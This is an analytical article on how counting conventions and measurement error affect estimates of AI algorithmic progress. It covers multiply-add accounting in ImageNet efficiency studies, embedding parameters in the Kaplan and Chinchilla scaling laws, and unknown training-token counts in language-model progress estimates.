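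The distribution assumed for true compute has to follow the compute trend and have a realistic spread around it. A flat distribution treats every value of true compute as equally likely. *Errors-in-variables Modeling of Personalized Treatment-Response Trajectories* notes that, with symmetric errors, this makes the model equivalent to one with Berkson error, and a Berkson model does not correct the fitted trend. The analyst also has to supply the error variance, or a reasonably tight range for it.

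Knowing the error variance does not fully remove bias in small samples. *Bias correction in a multivariate normal regression model with general parameterization* (2008) simulated 5,000 samples from a version of the problem in Wayne Fuller's 1987 textbook, in which the error variance is known. The standard maximum-likelihood estimates still had non-negligible bias in small to moderate samples. This matters for efficiency studies that have only a dozen models.

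A literature search in October 2026 found no published estimate of AI training efficiency that applies any of these corrections, though one of the newest papers may contain one. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error* reports that corrections are also rare in biomedical research, even though the methods are decades old, and suggests that one barrier is the lack of validation data. For AI models, validation data would be a set of training runs with both a public estimate and the developer's own log. Each developer who publishes a compute figure after outsiders have estimated it adds a model to that set.

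## ImageNet classifiers: one operation or two per multiply-add

Hernandez and Brown (2020) needed few outside estimates of training compute for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early measurement of algorithmic progress, because they trained most of the models themselves. Their baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1.28 million training images. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, and they reported a halving time of 16 months.

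They mostly used open-source versions of well-known networks, with the settings that came with them. For each network they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in an epoch and by the number of epochs it took to match their own copy of AlexNet. That copy had the right answer among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images, against 83.0% in the original AlexNet paper. For the newest network, EfficientNet-b0, they got the number of epochs from its developers. These networks held the efficiency record at some point:

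| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image, forward pass (billions) | Total operations (10¹⁵) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The totals are correct only if each image counts as three forward passes, to allow for the backward pass, but the formula under the paper's table omits the 3. The paper also labels the totals as teraflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations, when the numbers are in units of 10¹⁵ operations. Neither error affects the factor of 44, but anyone who copied AlexNet's total with the printed unit would record 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations instead of 2.7 × 10¹⁷, which is 86 times too many (own calculation).

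Even with operations counted directly, the result depended on the learning-rate schedule and on when AlexNet's training stopped. With the default settings, which cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 epochs, many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They also note that AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time about 17 months (own calculation).

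### Where the two rules come from

A multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition, is two floating-point operations, but modern chips usually do both in a single instruction, so some people count it as one. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the ResNet family of classifiers, gives "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)" for the 34-layer version. Its table of architectures lists 3.8 × 10⁹ for the 50-layer version, labelled only "FLOPs". A reader who looks only at the table could easily take this for the number of additions and multiplications, which is twice as high.

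Hernandez and Brown also counted a multiply-add once. They used a program called THOP, and the blog post *pytorch count flops* (2019) explains that THOP's figures must be doubled to match a processor's own counters. THOP gives 3.86 billion for ResNet-50, close to the ResNet paper's figure. It also almost exactly matches the published figures for MobileNet and ShuffleNet, so those must count a multiply-add once too.

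Two years earlier, OpenAI had counted each multiply-add as two operations. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated the training compute behind headline AI results and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The appendix multiplies the multiply-adds in a forward pass by 2, for the two operations, and by 3, for the forward and backward passes. For AlexNet this gives 470 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's other published total for the same network is 266 × 10¹⁵, and nearly all of the difference comes from the counting rule.

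Chip makers usually count a fused multiply-add as two FLOP when they state peak speeds, and Epoch AI does the same so that its operation counts agree with its hardware estimates. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute both by counting operations and from GPU time. The GPU-time estimate, which assumed 33% utilisation, was 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI had counted each multiply-add as one operation, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of two, and a database that mixed the two methods would have made models with counted operations look twice as efficient as the others.

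Vision researchers never agreed on whether to count a multiply-add as one operation or two. *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) counts two, as does *AutoPruner* (2018), a paper on shrinking trained networks, which recalculates competing methods' figures the same way for a fair comparison. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts one and notes that there is "no clear consensus". In May 2026, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, called the inconsistency the most common source of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers.

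Some software also counts a multiply-add as one operation. The "get_total_flops" function in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, returns the multiply-adds of the forward pass only. Multiplying its output by the number of training images gives a sixth of the training compute. A user on a forum for developers of PyTorch, another such library, found that *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter* also returned multiply-adds and posted a version that doubles them.

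Other differences between counting rules are usually much smaller. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) counts 5 FLOP for each activation, a simple function that the network applies to every output of a layer, while *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) counts none. With 3 × 3 filters on 64 channels, computing each output takes 1,152 FLOP before the activation, so the activation adds 0.4% (own calculation).

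### What happens when a series mixes the rules

Counting a multiply-add as one operation or two doesn't change the measured efficiency gain, as long as the same rule applies to every model. Doubling every total in the table above would still leave a 44-fold gain. The rule also cancels out when researchers multiply gains from different sources, because each gain is a ratio between models counted the same way. For example, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute from *AI and Compute* by their own 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018.

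The trend changes when multiply-adds are counted differently for the oldest and newest models. The table below shows the effect on the 44-fold gain. It uses a period of exactly seven years, so the halving time for that gain is 15.4 months instead of the published 16.

| What one end of the series leaves out | Newest model too low | Oldest model too low |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 44 times, 15.4 months | 44 times, 15.4 months |
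| the second operation in each multiply-add | 88 times, 13.0 months | 22 times, 18.8 months |
| the backward pass | 132 times, 11.9 months | 15 times, 21.7 months |
| both | 264 times, 10.4 months | 7.3 times, 29.2 months |

*(Own calculation.)*

Such a mistake would be easy to make with these data. Someone who took AlexNet's compute from *AI and Compute* and EfficientNet's from Hernandez and Brown would find a 78-fold gain and a halving time of 13.3 months (own calculation). OpenAI's public tracker of efficiency records, *AI and efficiency*, refers contributors to both documents for sample calculations. Hernandez and Brown's own series could also have gone wrong at its last point, EfficientNet-b0. It is the only network in their table without a THOP count, and they used the figure from its developers' paper. That paper almost certainly counted each multiply-add as one operation, as the other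 papers on small networks did, so Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is probably right.

A change in the counting rule partway through the period can affect a fitted trend more than the same mismatch affects a comparison of the two endpoints. If many models are spread evenly over the seven years, and each multiply-add counts as two operations in the older half but one in the newer half, the error changes with date. The fitted halving time then falls from 15.4 to 12.1 months, while comparing only the endpoints gives 13.0 months (own calculation).

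Hernandez and Brown's abstract gives the period of the gain as seven years, but a table in the paper lists six, which would make the halving time 13.2 months (own calculation). Counting EfficientNet by the wrong rule would produce nearly the same change in the halving time.

Their result for machine translation has a larger problem. They estimated that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a translation system from three years earlier, which gives a halving time of 6 months. For Seq2Seq they used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and credited the figure to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*. But its appendix lists 7.3 × 10¹⁸ from counting operations and 8.1 × 10¹⁸ from GPU time. With either of these, the gain is only 11 or 12 times and the halving time about 10 months (own calculation). The larger figure is almost exactly five times the GPU-time estimate, so it may be the compute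 for an ensemble, several networks whose predictions are combined. *AI and Compute* ignored ensembles, according to its original caption, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces. Whether to count ensembles is debatable, but the choice affects this result more than the multiply-add rule would.

### A fit to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu used developers' published compute and accuracy figures for their models. They extended a 2020 dataset of 124 image classifiers (a hundred, according to Epoch AI's summary) and took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations, which made up most of Hernandez and Brown's data, because they found their accuracy unreliable. They also left out networks found by automated architecture search, which should exclude EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold gain.

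In their model, a classifier's accuracy P depends on an effective compute budget C and an effective data budget D:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

The data budget has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a model that is short of compute scores badly however much data it has. The fitted slopes give a halving time of 8.1 months (own calculation). The published figure of nine months is an average over bootstrap samples, and its unrounded 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

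The only noise term in this model applies to accuracy, so the compute figures are treated as exact. The paper's appendix on compute explains how to count operations but does not mention multiply-adds. The paper probably counts each one as two operations, because its figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, is the same as OpenAI's from 2018. Compute for later models could be underestimated. Epoch AI's current instructions tell estimators to count two, but also let them use a paper's reported forward-pass FLOP figure directly. For ResNet, this would halve the compute, because the ResNet paper counts each multiply-add as one operation. The public dataset can be checked for this error. He and colleagues trained on up to 1.5 × 10⁸ images, including repeats, so the entry for ResNet-50 should be about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An entry of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ would mean that the reported figure was not doubled (own calculation).

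If estimators had forgotten to double the compute figures for every classifier from the second half of 2012–2022, the corrected halving time would be about 9.0 months instead of 8.1 (own calculation, assuming a linear model and classifiers spread evenly over time).

Forgetting the doubling at random could do more damage, because it causes attenuation. The amount of attenuation depends on the spread of compute at a given date. Seven of the networks that Hernandez and Brown re-ran date from 2015 and 2016, and their operations per image have a standard deviation of 0.46 orders of magnitude. Suppose that the true spread in training compute at a given date is the same, which assumes that all models train for the same number of epochs. Suppose also that compute grew 4.2 times a year. If a random half of the records had missed the doubling, true progress would be 2.2 times a year instead of the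 fitted 2.8, and the halving time would be 10.5 months instead of 8.1. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the corrected halving time would be 8.5 months (own calculation). The larger spread may be closer to the truth, since the sample also contains much larger models that trained on extra data.

These effects are small next to the published interval, which runs from 1.4 to 10 times when expressed as yearly progress. A mistake about multiply-adds at one end of Hernandez and Brown's series moves their result only between 1.6 and 1.9 times per year (own calculation). The interval is wide partly because the dataset is small. Erdil and Besiroglu report that different parameter values often fit almost equally well, and that models are concentrated in the later years, so they could not test whether the rate of progress had changed over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*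 now says that such estimates depend on "dubious statistical assumptions", and that relaxing some of them could change the result by nearly an order of magnitude.

Erdil and Besiroglu call their nine-month halving time consistent with the earlier 16 months. This is true, but the interval is so wide that it is weak evidence of agreement. They give two reasons for the gap. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Their own model doesn't support this, because it predicts nearly the same halving time at 60% accuracy (7.7 months) as at 70% (7.5 months), and AlexNet gets about 63%. The predicted time falls sharply only near the highest accuracies, to 0.67 months at 88%, an accuracy far above that of any early model in the data. The second reason is that better software libraries helped the newer models, while re-implementations give old networks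 the same benefit. But a faster library doesn't change the number of operations in a network, so it could only affect records that they estimated from GPU time and an assumed utilisation.

Attenuation could explain the gap, though nobody has shown that it does. If the true halving time were 16 months and compute grew 4.2 times a year, a reliability ratio of 0.79 would make the fitted halving time 8.1 months. With the narrow spread of 0.46 orders of magnitude, errors would produce that ratio if 90% of the compute figures were within a factor of 2.4 of the true value. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the errors would have to be up to sevenfold (own calculation). OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3 in its 2018 estimates, many of them for the same kind of network, so errors of up to 2.4 times are plausible but sevenfold errors are not.

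## The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws: which parameters are counted

A rule for counting multiply-adds does not distort results if researchers apply it to every model. But leaving out embedding parameters, which store a language model's vocabulary, distorts results even when researchers do it consistently, because embeddings make up most of a tiny model's parameters and almost none of a huge one's. This omission is a large part of why the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies gave conflicting advice on how to use a training budget.

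Both studies fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) from its number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × P × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best P grows as C^0.73, which means D grows as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow as about C^0.5. With 100 times more compute, a developer who followed Kaplan would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text, while one who followed Hoffmann would increase both tenfold (own calculation).

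Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, then tested their law on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but four times as much training data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters. This result supported the newer law but did not show what was wrong with the older one. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each training update is, to the length of each run.

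### How the omission bends the exponent

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and often one for each position in the text. The length of the list is the model's width, d, so the number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to d. The number of other parameters grows roughly as d³, because wider models usually also have more layers.

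The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions. Its embeddings therefore have 51,281 × 768 = 39 million parameters, or 32% of its 124 million. GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, has 0.64 billion embedding parameters out of 175 billion, or 0.37% (0.35% without the position embeddings). Leaving them out makes the compute estimate too low by a factor of 1.46 for the small GPT-2 and 1.004 for GPT-3 (own calculation).

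Looking up an embedding takes no arithmetic, but the model's last layer, the head, multiplies its input by a table of the same size to score every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's models used one table for both, so leaving it out of the parameter count also left out the head's arithmetic.

Suppose that the optimal total parameter count P and number of training tokens D both grow as compute C to the power 0.5, and consider models so small that most of their parameters are embeddings. When compute rises 100-fold, P and D each rise tenfold. P is nearly proportional to the width d, so d also rises tenfold and the number of non-embedding parameters rises 1,000-fold. Recorded compute, which is 6 × non-embedding parameters × tokens, rises 10,000-fold. The fitted exponent is then log 1,000 / log 10,000 = 0.75, close to Kaplan's 0.73 (own calculation). For very large models, the total and non-embedding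 parameter counts agree and the exponent is 0.5.

Between these extremes the exponent is even higher. At the small end, adding non-embedding parameters barely changes the total size, so it improves performance little. As the embeddings' share falls, each addition helps more, and the optimal non-embedding parameter count rises quickly with compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) derives a formula for the exponent at each size. It gives 0.83 at 100,000 non-embedding parameters, nearly 1 at about 2 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion (own calculation). Kaplan's models covered this range.

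### Two explanations of the gap

Pearce and Song first tested the explanation by simulation. They applied the loss formula fitted to the Chinchilla data to 20 models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left the embeddings out of the parameter counts. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with constants refitted by Epoch AI. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a collection of books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. With all parameters counted, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 under different learning-rate schedules, which is evidence against Hoffmann's suspicion about the schedule, though using one untuned learning rate for every model raised it to 0.58. These models were far smaller than most of Kaplan's, so the experiment confirms that leaving out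 embeddings raises the exponent but is weak evidence of how much it did so in the original study.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at about Kaplan's scale. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on two sets of web text. Starting from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up, they corrected one thing at a time:

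| Set-up, each row adding to the one above | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | |
| Count the head's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 38% and 48% |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 31% and 28% |
| Tune the optimiser for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 31% and 25% |

*(Shares are own calculations.)*

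During warmup, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small compute budgets finished training before the warmup ended or soon after, so they needed more tokens than they otherwise would have. This raised the best D at small budgets and made D seem to grow slowly with compute. The last correction mostly concerns the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates. Kaplan's team used a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, which left the small models only a few hundred updates.

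Porian and colleagues also tested Hoffmann's suspicion about learning-rate decay. Fitting the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final set-up reached 0.5 with no decay.

The two studies attribute different shares of the gap to the counting error, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. His team knew that the large batch had hurt the small models, and correcting for this with a formula gave the better-known 0.73. Pearce and Song explain only the drop from 0.73 to 0.5. Applying their formula to the model sizes in Porian's experiments gives an exponent of roughly 0.75 from miscounting alone (own calculation). Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they kept the tuned optimiser but brought back both the old count and the long warmup. The counting error may therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the published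 exponents, while the batch size explains much of the difference between 0.88 and 0.73. But Porian's test restored both errors together, so it doesn't isolate the warmup's effect.

Later researchers have mostly accepted this explanation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists Porian's three factors as the reasons the two laws differ.

The exponent of 0.5 is uncertain. Hoffmann's constants imply 0.46, and Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted them and got 0.51. It also questions Hoffmann's confidence intervals. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of Hoffmann's methods, in which researchers train models of several sizes with equal compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. It also lists later estimates by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which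 range from 0.45 to 0.58 depending on the data. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula that combines features of both laws, and at the compute of today's largest models its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. None of these results supports a return to 0.73, but the best split of compute between parameters and tokens for a very large model depends on the choice of formula.

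### Conventions in other studies

Scaling studies still count parameters in at least three ways. Some include every parameter, some leave out all the embeddings, and Porian and colleagues count the output table (the head) but not the input table, which most closely matches the number of arithmetic operations. "Non-embedding" is ambiguous when a model has separate input and output tables, because the term may or may not exclude the head. Pearce and Song group a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues with Kaplan's, which left out all the embeddings, whereas Porian and colleagues think Hu's study counted the head, as theirs did.

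Among Porian's 16 models, Kaplan's count omits 93.5% of the parameters in the smallest and 8.4% in the largest. Omitting the attention layers' extra operations, as the 6 × P × D shortcut also does, understates compute by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. That factor hardly changes with model size, so it barely affects the exponent.

In a dataset for measuring algorithmic progress, leaving out embedding parameters would make small models appear to have used less training compute than they did. Old models are mostly small, so measured progress would be too slow. The effect is slight among leading models, as embeddings are only about 5% of the parameters in the largest GPT-2 (own calculation). It could be serious for older research models. According to Ho and colleagues, models tested on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, typically have a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens. At a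 width of 512, a single full embedding table for that vocabulary has 137 million parameters (own calculation), which could easily be more than the rest of the network.

The choice of law also affects how much compute an improvement in loss is equivalent to. Kaplan's team found that loss falls as compute to the power −0.057, with no lower limit. Hoffmann's formula includes a minimum loss, and only the loss above it falls with compute. Near GPT-3's scale, cutting loss by 1% takes about 1.2 times as much compute under Kaplan's law and 1.5 times as much under Hoffmann's (own calculation). An algorithm that cuts loss by 1% would therefore count as a larger compute saving under Hoffmann's law.

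### Whether the correction counts as progress

Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan's scaling law to the Chinchilla law. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss possible under Kaplan's formula, then the compute needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. At their overall rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute needed every 8.4 months, these savings equal 7 and 17 months of progress (own calculation). The two formulas come from different data, so the ratios may also reflect differences between the datasets.

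*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses Hoffmann's formula throughout and changes only the split between parameters and tokens. It finds a 3.7-fold saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The same equation gives 2.2-fold at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and 11-fold at GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ (own calculation). The saving grows with scale because the splits recommended by the two laws diverge as compute budgets rise.

But developers did not follow Kaplan's law strictly. At GPT-3's budget, the law implies a model of about 500 billion parameters trained on 0.2 tokens per parameter (own calculation). Ho and colleagues describe the actual ratios, 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and 1.44 for PaLM, as close to Kaplan's recommendation, but they are several times higher. Hoffmann's formula, applied to these actual ratios, gives a saving of 3.0-fold for GPT-3 and 3.6-fold for PaLM, close to Ho's figure. Epoch AI's refitted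 constants give only about 1.7-fold for both (own calculation). The saving attributed to the Chinchilla law is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, even though the parameter and token counts of both models are known.

The saving counts as algorithmic progress under the usual definition, and Chinchilla's results against Gopher show that the gain was real for anyone who had been training oversized models.

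The objection is that the mistake caused part of the inefficiency. If developers before 2020 had trained on more tokens per parameter, Kaplan's law made their training less efficient, and Hoffmann's restored the lost efficiency. The measured rate would then depend heavily on the starting date. Suppose that other algorithms improved 3-fold a year throughout, and that the mistake made training 3 times less efficient from 2020 until developers corrected it in 2022. A comparison of models from 2021 and 2023 would show progress of 5.2 times a year, while one of models from 2019 and 2023 would show the true 3 times (own calculation). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cautions that it is unclear which ratio of tokens to parameters many models followed, so nobody can say how much of the gain was regained efficiency.

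The correction is a poor basis for extrapolation because developers who already split their compute well between parameters and training tokens cannot get the same gain again. Fitting a trend across 2022 wrongly spreads that one-time gain into a steady yearly rate.

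## Language models of 2012–2023: unknown numbers of training tokens

The researchers who derived the scaling laws trained their own models, so they knew how many tokens each one had processed. Ho and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to other people's models, and had to look for the inputs in published papers. They found that the compute needed for a given quality of language modelling halves about every eight months, and this became the standard figure. But many of the papers omit how many times the developers repeated their training text, and how an analyst handles that gap can change the halving time more than almost any other choice in the study.

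The March 2024 preprint of the study gives a halving time of 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3). Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors for the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the halving time fell to 6.1 months (about 2.5 to 15). The estimate of yearly progress therefore rose from 2.7 to 3.9 times (own calculation). Both abstracts say "approximately" eight months. In the published version, that figure comes from pooling several forms of the model, which gives a median of 7.5 months.

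### How the two rates combine

Ho and colleagues started with about 410 models from 226 papers, with scores on WikiText-103, the smaller WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). The score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Its logarithm is the loss. For 231 models, they had the score, date, parameter count and training data size. They then kept at most three models per paper.

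Hoffmann's formula splits the loss into a minimum, a part that shrinks with more parameters and a part that shrinks with more data. Ho and colleagues left out the minimum, which their data could not pin down, and let the other two parts also shrink with time:

L = exp[a − α_year × t − α_param × ln(P/P₀)] + exp[b − β_year × t − β_data × ln(D/D₀)]

Here L is the loss, t is the time in years since a reference date, P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. P₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the dataset. The constants a and b differ between the three benchmarks, while the other four coefficients are the same for all. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted language models left out of the fit. They chose this one because it predicted about as well as the best one and gives a single rate of progress.

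One year of newer algorithms lowers the first part of the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by exp(α_year/α_param) would, and the second part works the same way for data. Compute is about 6 × P × D, so the two gains multiply and the halving times combine as

1/T = 1/T_P + 1/T_D, with T_P = ln 2 × α_param/α_year and T_D = ln 2 × β_data/β_year

The preprint's coefficients are α_year = 0.004, α_param = 0.068, β_year = 0.036 and β_data = 0.040. The parameters needed therefore fall by a factor of 1.06 a year, and the data needed by a factor of 2.5. The combined factor is 2.6 a year, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4 months (own calculation).

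Nearly all of the measured progress is in the use of data, and it is calculated by dividing one small, uncertain number by another. Setting β_data alone to the ends of its 95% interval, 0.023 and 0.062, gives halving times of 5.1 and 13.0 months, which span almost all of the study's interval (own calculation). Errors in the token counts affect this same slope.

### Filling in missing inputs

Ho and colleagues used the parameter count reported in each paper when there was one. If a paper followed a well-known model and gave no size, they used the earlier model's count. For the rest, they relied on other papers that mention the model or, for recurrent networks (an older kind of language model), calculated the count from the layers. Copying an earlier model's size introduces mostly Berkson error, which is fairly harmless if the follow-up models were about as large on average as the models they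 followed. If they were usually larger, the records understate the size of recent models and make progress look too fast.

For epochs they used the paper's number or calculated it:

epochs = context length × batch size × training steps / tokens in the dataset

Context length is the number of tokens in one training example, and batch size is the number of examples per update. An error in any factor changes the estimate by the same proportion. For example, some papers give the batch size per chip, and an estimator who mistakes it for the total on an eight-chip run will get an eighth of the true number of epochs.

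Multiplying these epochs by the dataset size gives the number of tokens the model processed, and the dataset size cancels out. A mistake in the dataset size therefore doesn't affect the processed tokens of these models, although it carries over in full to the main fit. The dataset size generally includes data for fine-tuning on the benchmark. The study leaves out post-training methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

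### Whether to count repeated text

In the main fit, D is the size of the dataset, with each token counted once, so 6 × P × D underestimates the training compute of any model trained for more than one epoch. Penn Treebank has only about a million words of training text, and some papers in the sample report 100 to 1,000 epochs.

Early models in the sample often trained only on the benchmark's own text, while later ones usually trained on much larger collections, which developers have less reason to go through more than once. Counting each token once would therefore understate the compute of old models most and make progress look too slow. If the typical number of epochs fell from 100 to 1 over nine years, counting every epoch would raise estimated progress from 2.7-fold to 4.5-fold a year and shorten the halving time from 8.4 to 5.5 months (own calculation, treating a repeated token as equal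 to a new one).

But repeated tokens lower a model's loss less than new ones do. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that the benefit of repetition drops sharply after about four epochs. A model trained for 1,000 epochs processes a huge number of tokens, most of which do little to lower its loss. In a regression, this acts much like random error in D and makes progress look too fast. Training compute depends on all the processed tokens, whereas the scaling law requires a count closer to the useful ones.

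Ho and colleagues tested three definitions of D: dataset size, tokens processed, and tokens processed with diminishing returns for repeats. The number of epochs was unknown for about 90 models in the preprint and 100 in the published version, so they either dropped these models or assumed one epoch.

| Definition of D | Models with unknown epochs | Halving time in months, preprint | Halving time in months, published version |
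|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | kept | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens processed | dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens processed | one epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns | dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns | one epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

*(Medians, with 95% intervals from 100 bootstrap samples.)*

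In the preprint, the definition matters only in the smaller sample of models with known epochs. There, giving less credit to repeated data lengthens the halving time from 3.5 to 5.7 months, which lowers yearly progress from 10.8-fold to 4.3-fold (own calculation). Across all models, the three definitions give halving times of 8.4, 9.1 and 9.2 months.

The large change, from 9.1 to 3.5 months, occurs when the 90 models are removed. This also removes their made-up epoch counts, so the comparison cannot show whether the models or the counts matter. The missing test is to fit the original definition, dataset size, to only the models with known epochs. A result near 8 months would mean that the definition, not the smaller sample, explains the short halving time, while a result near 4 would mean that the sample explains it. The code and data are public, so anyone could run this test.

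The diminishing-returns definition lies between the other two, so dataset size would probably give more than 5.7 months in the smaller sample. If so, the definition accounts for at least 2.2 months of the 4.9-month difference between 8.4 and 3.5, and the change of sample for at most 2.7. This is only a guess, and it conflicts with the published figures, in which the definition makes little difference among models with known epochs (3.0 against 3.4 months). By those figures, the smaller sample would explain most of the fall from 6.1 months.

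One epoch is a poor guess for a missing value because it is close to the minimum, so nearly all the errors are underestimates. Their effect on the trend depends on which models lack a count. If these are mostly old models, the records understate early compute and progress looks too slow. If they are spread evenly over the years, some records are far too low and others are correct, which adds scatter to D and makes progress look too fast. The result changed from 9.1 to 1.7 months between the two versions, so this test can settle little.

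The lower limit of −7.3 months in the published version is a negative halving time, which means that algorithms got worse. Because the halving time is the inverse of a rate, resamples with a rate close to zero produce very long times, positive or negative. Ho and colleagues conclude that this fit found no statistically significant improvement and that assuming one epoch may be a bad strategy.

The fit to processed tokens without the 90 models is also hard to believe. The preprint's coefficients imply that the data needed for a given loss fell 23-fold every year while the parameters needed rose by two thirds (own calculation). No known innovation between 2012 and 2023 came close to that. The slope on data fell from 0.040 to 0.024, as expected if much of the variation in processed tokens had no effect on the loss.

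The other checks in the preprint changed the result much less. Adding a minimum loss gave 8.8 months, adding a term for vocabulary size gave 8.0 months, and allowing for similarity between models from the same paper gave 8.1 months. The preprint calls the main result robust to the choice of token count, while the published version more cautiously describes these estimates as highly noisy. That seems right, since the preprint's interval for the 3.5-month result corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.5 to 380 times per year (own calculation).

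### Why the two date terms are hard to separate

Neither date coefficient is statistically significant in the preprint. The 95% interval is −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. The combined rate is significant, however, because the errors offset each other: resamples that give a high value for one coefficient give a low value for the other. The sum of the two was positive in 95.2% of resamples.

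This happens because each model has only one date and one loss. Newer models have a lower loss than their size and data would suggest, and the improvement can be attributed to either the parameter part or the data part of the formula. Telling them apart would require models for which one part of the loss is negligible, and no such models exist under the fitted exponents. For the smallest models, the parameter part is about 2.5 and the data part about 2.2 on WikiText-103. Using 100,000 times more parameters would lower the parameter part by only 54%, and 100,000 times more data would lower the data part by only 37% (own calculation).

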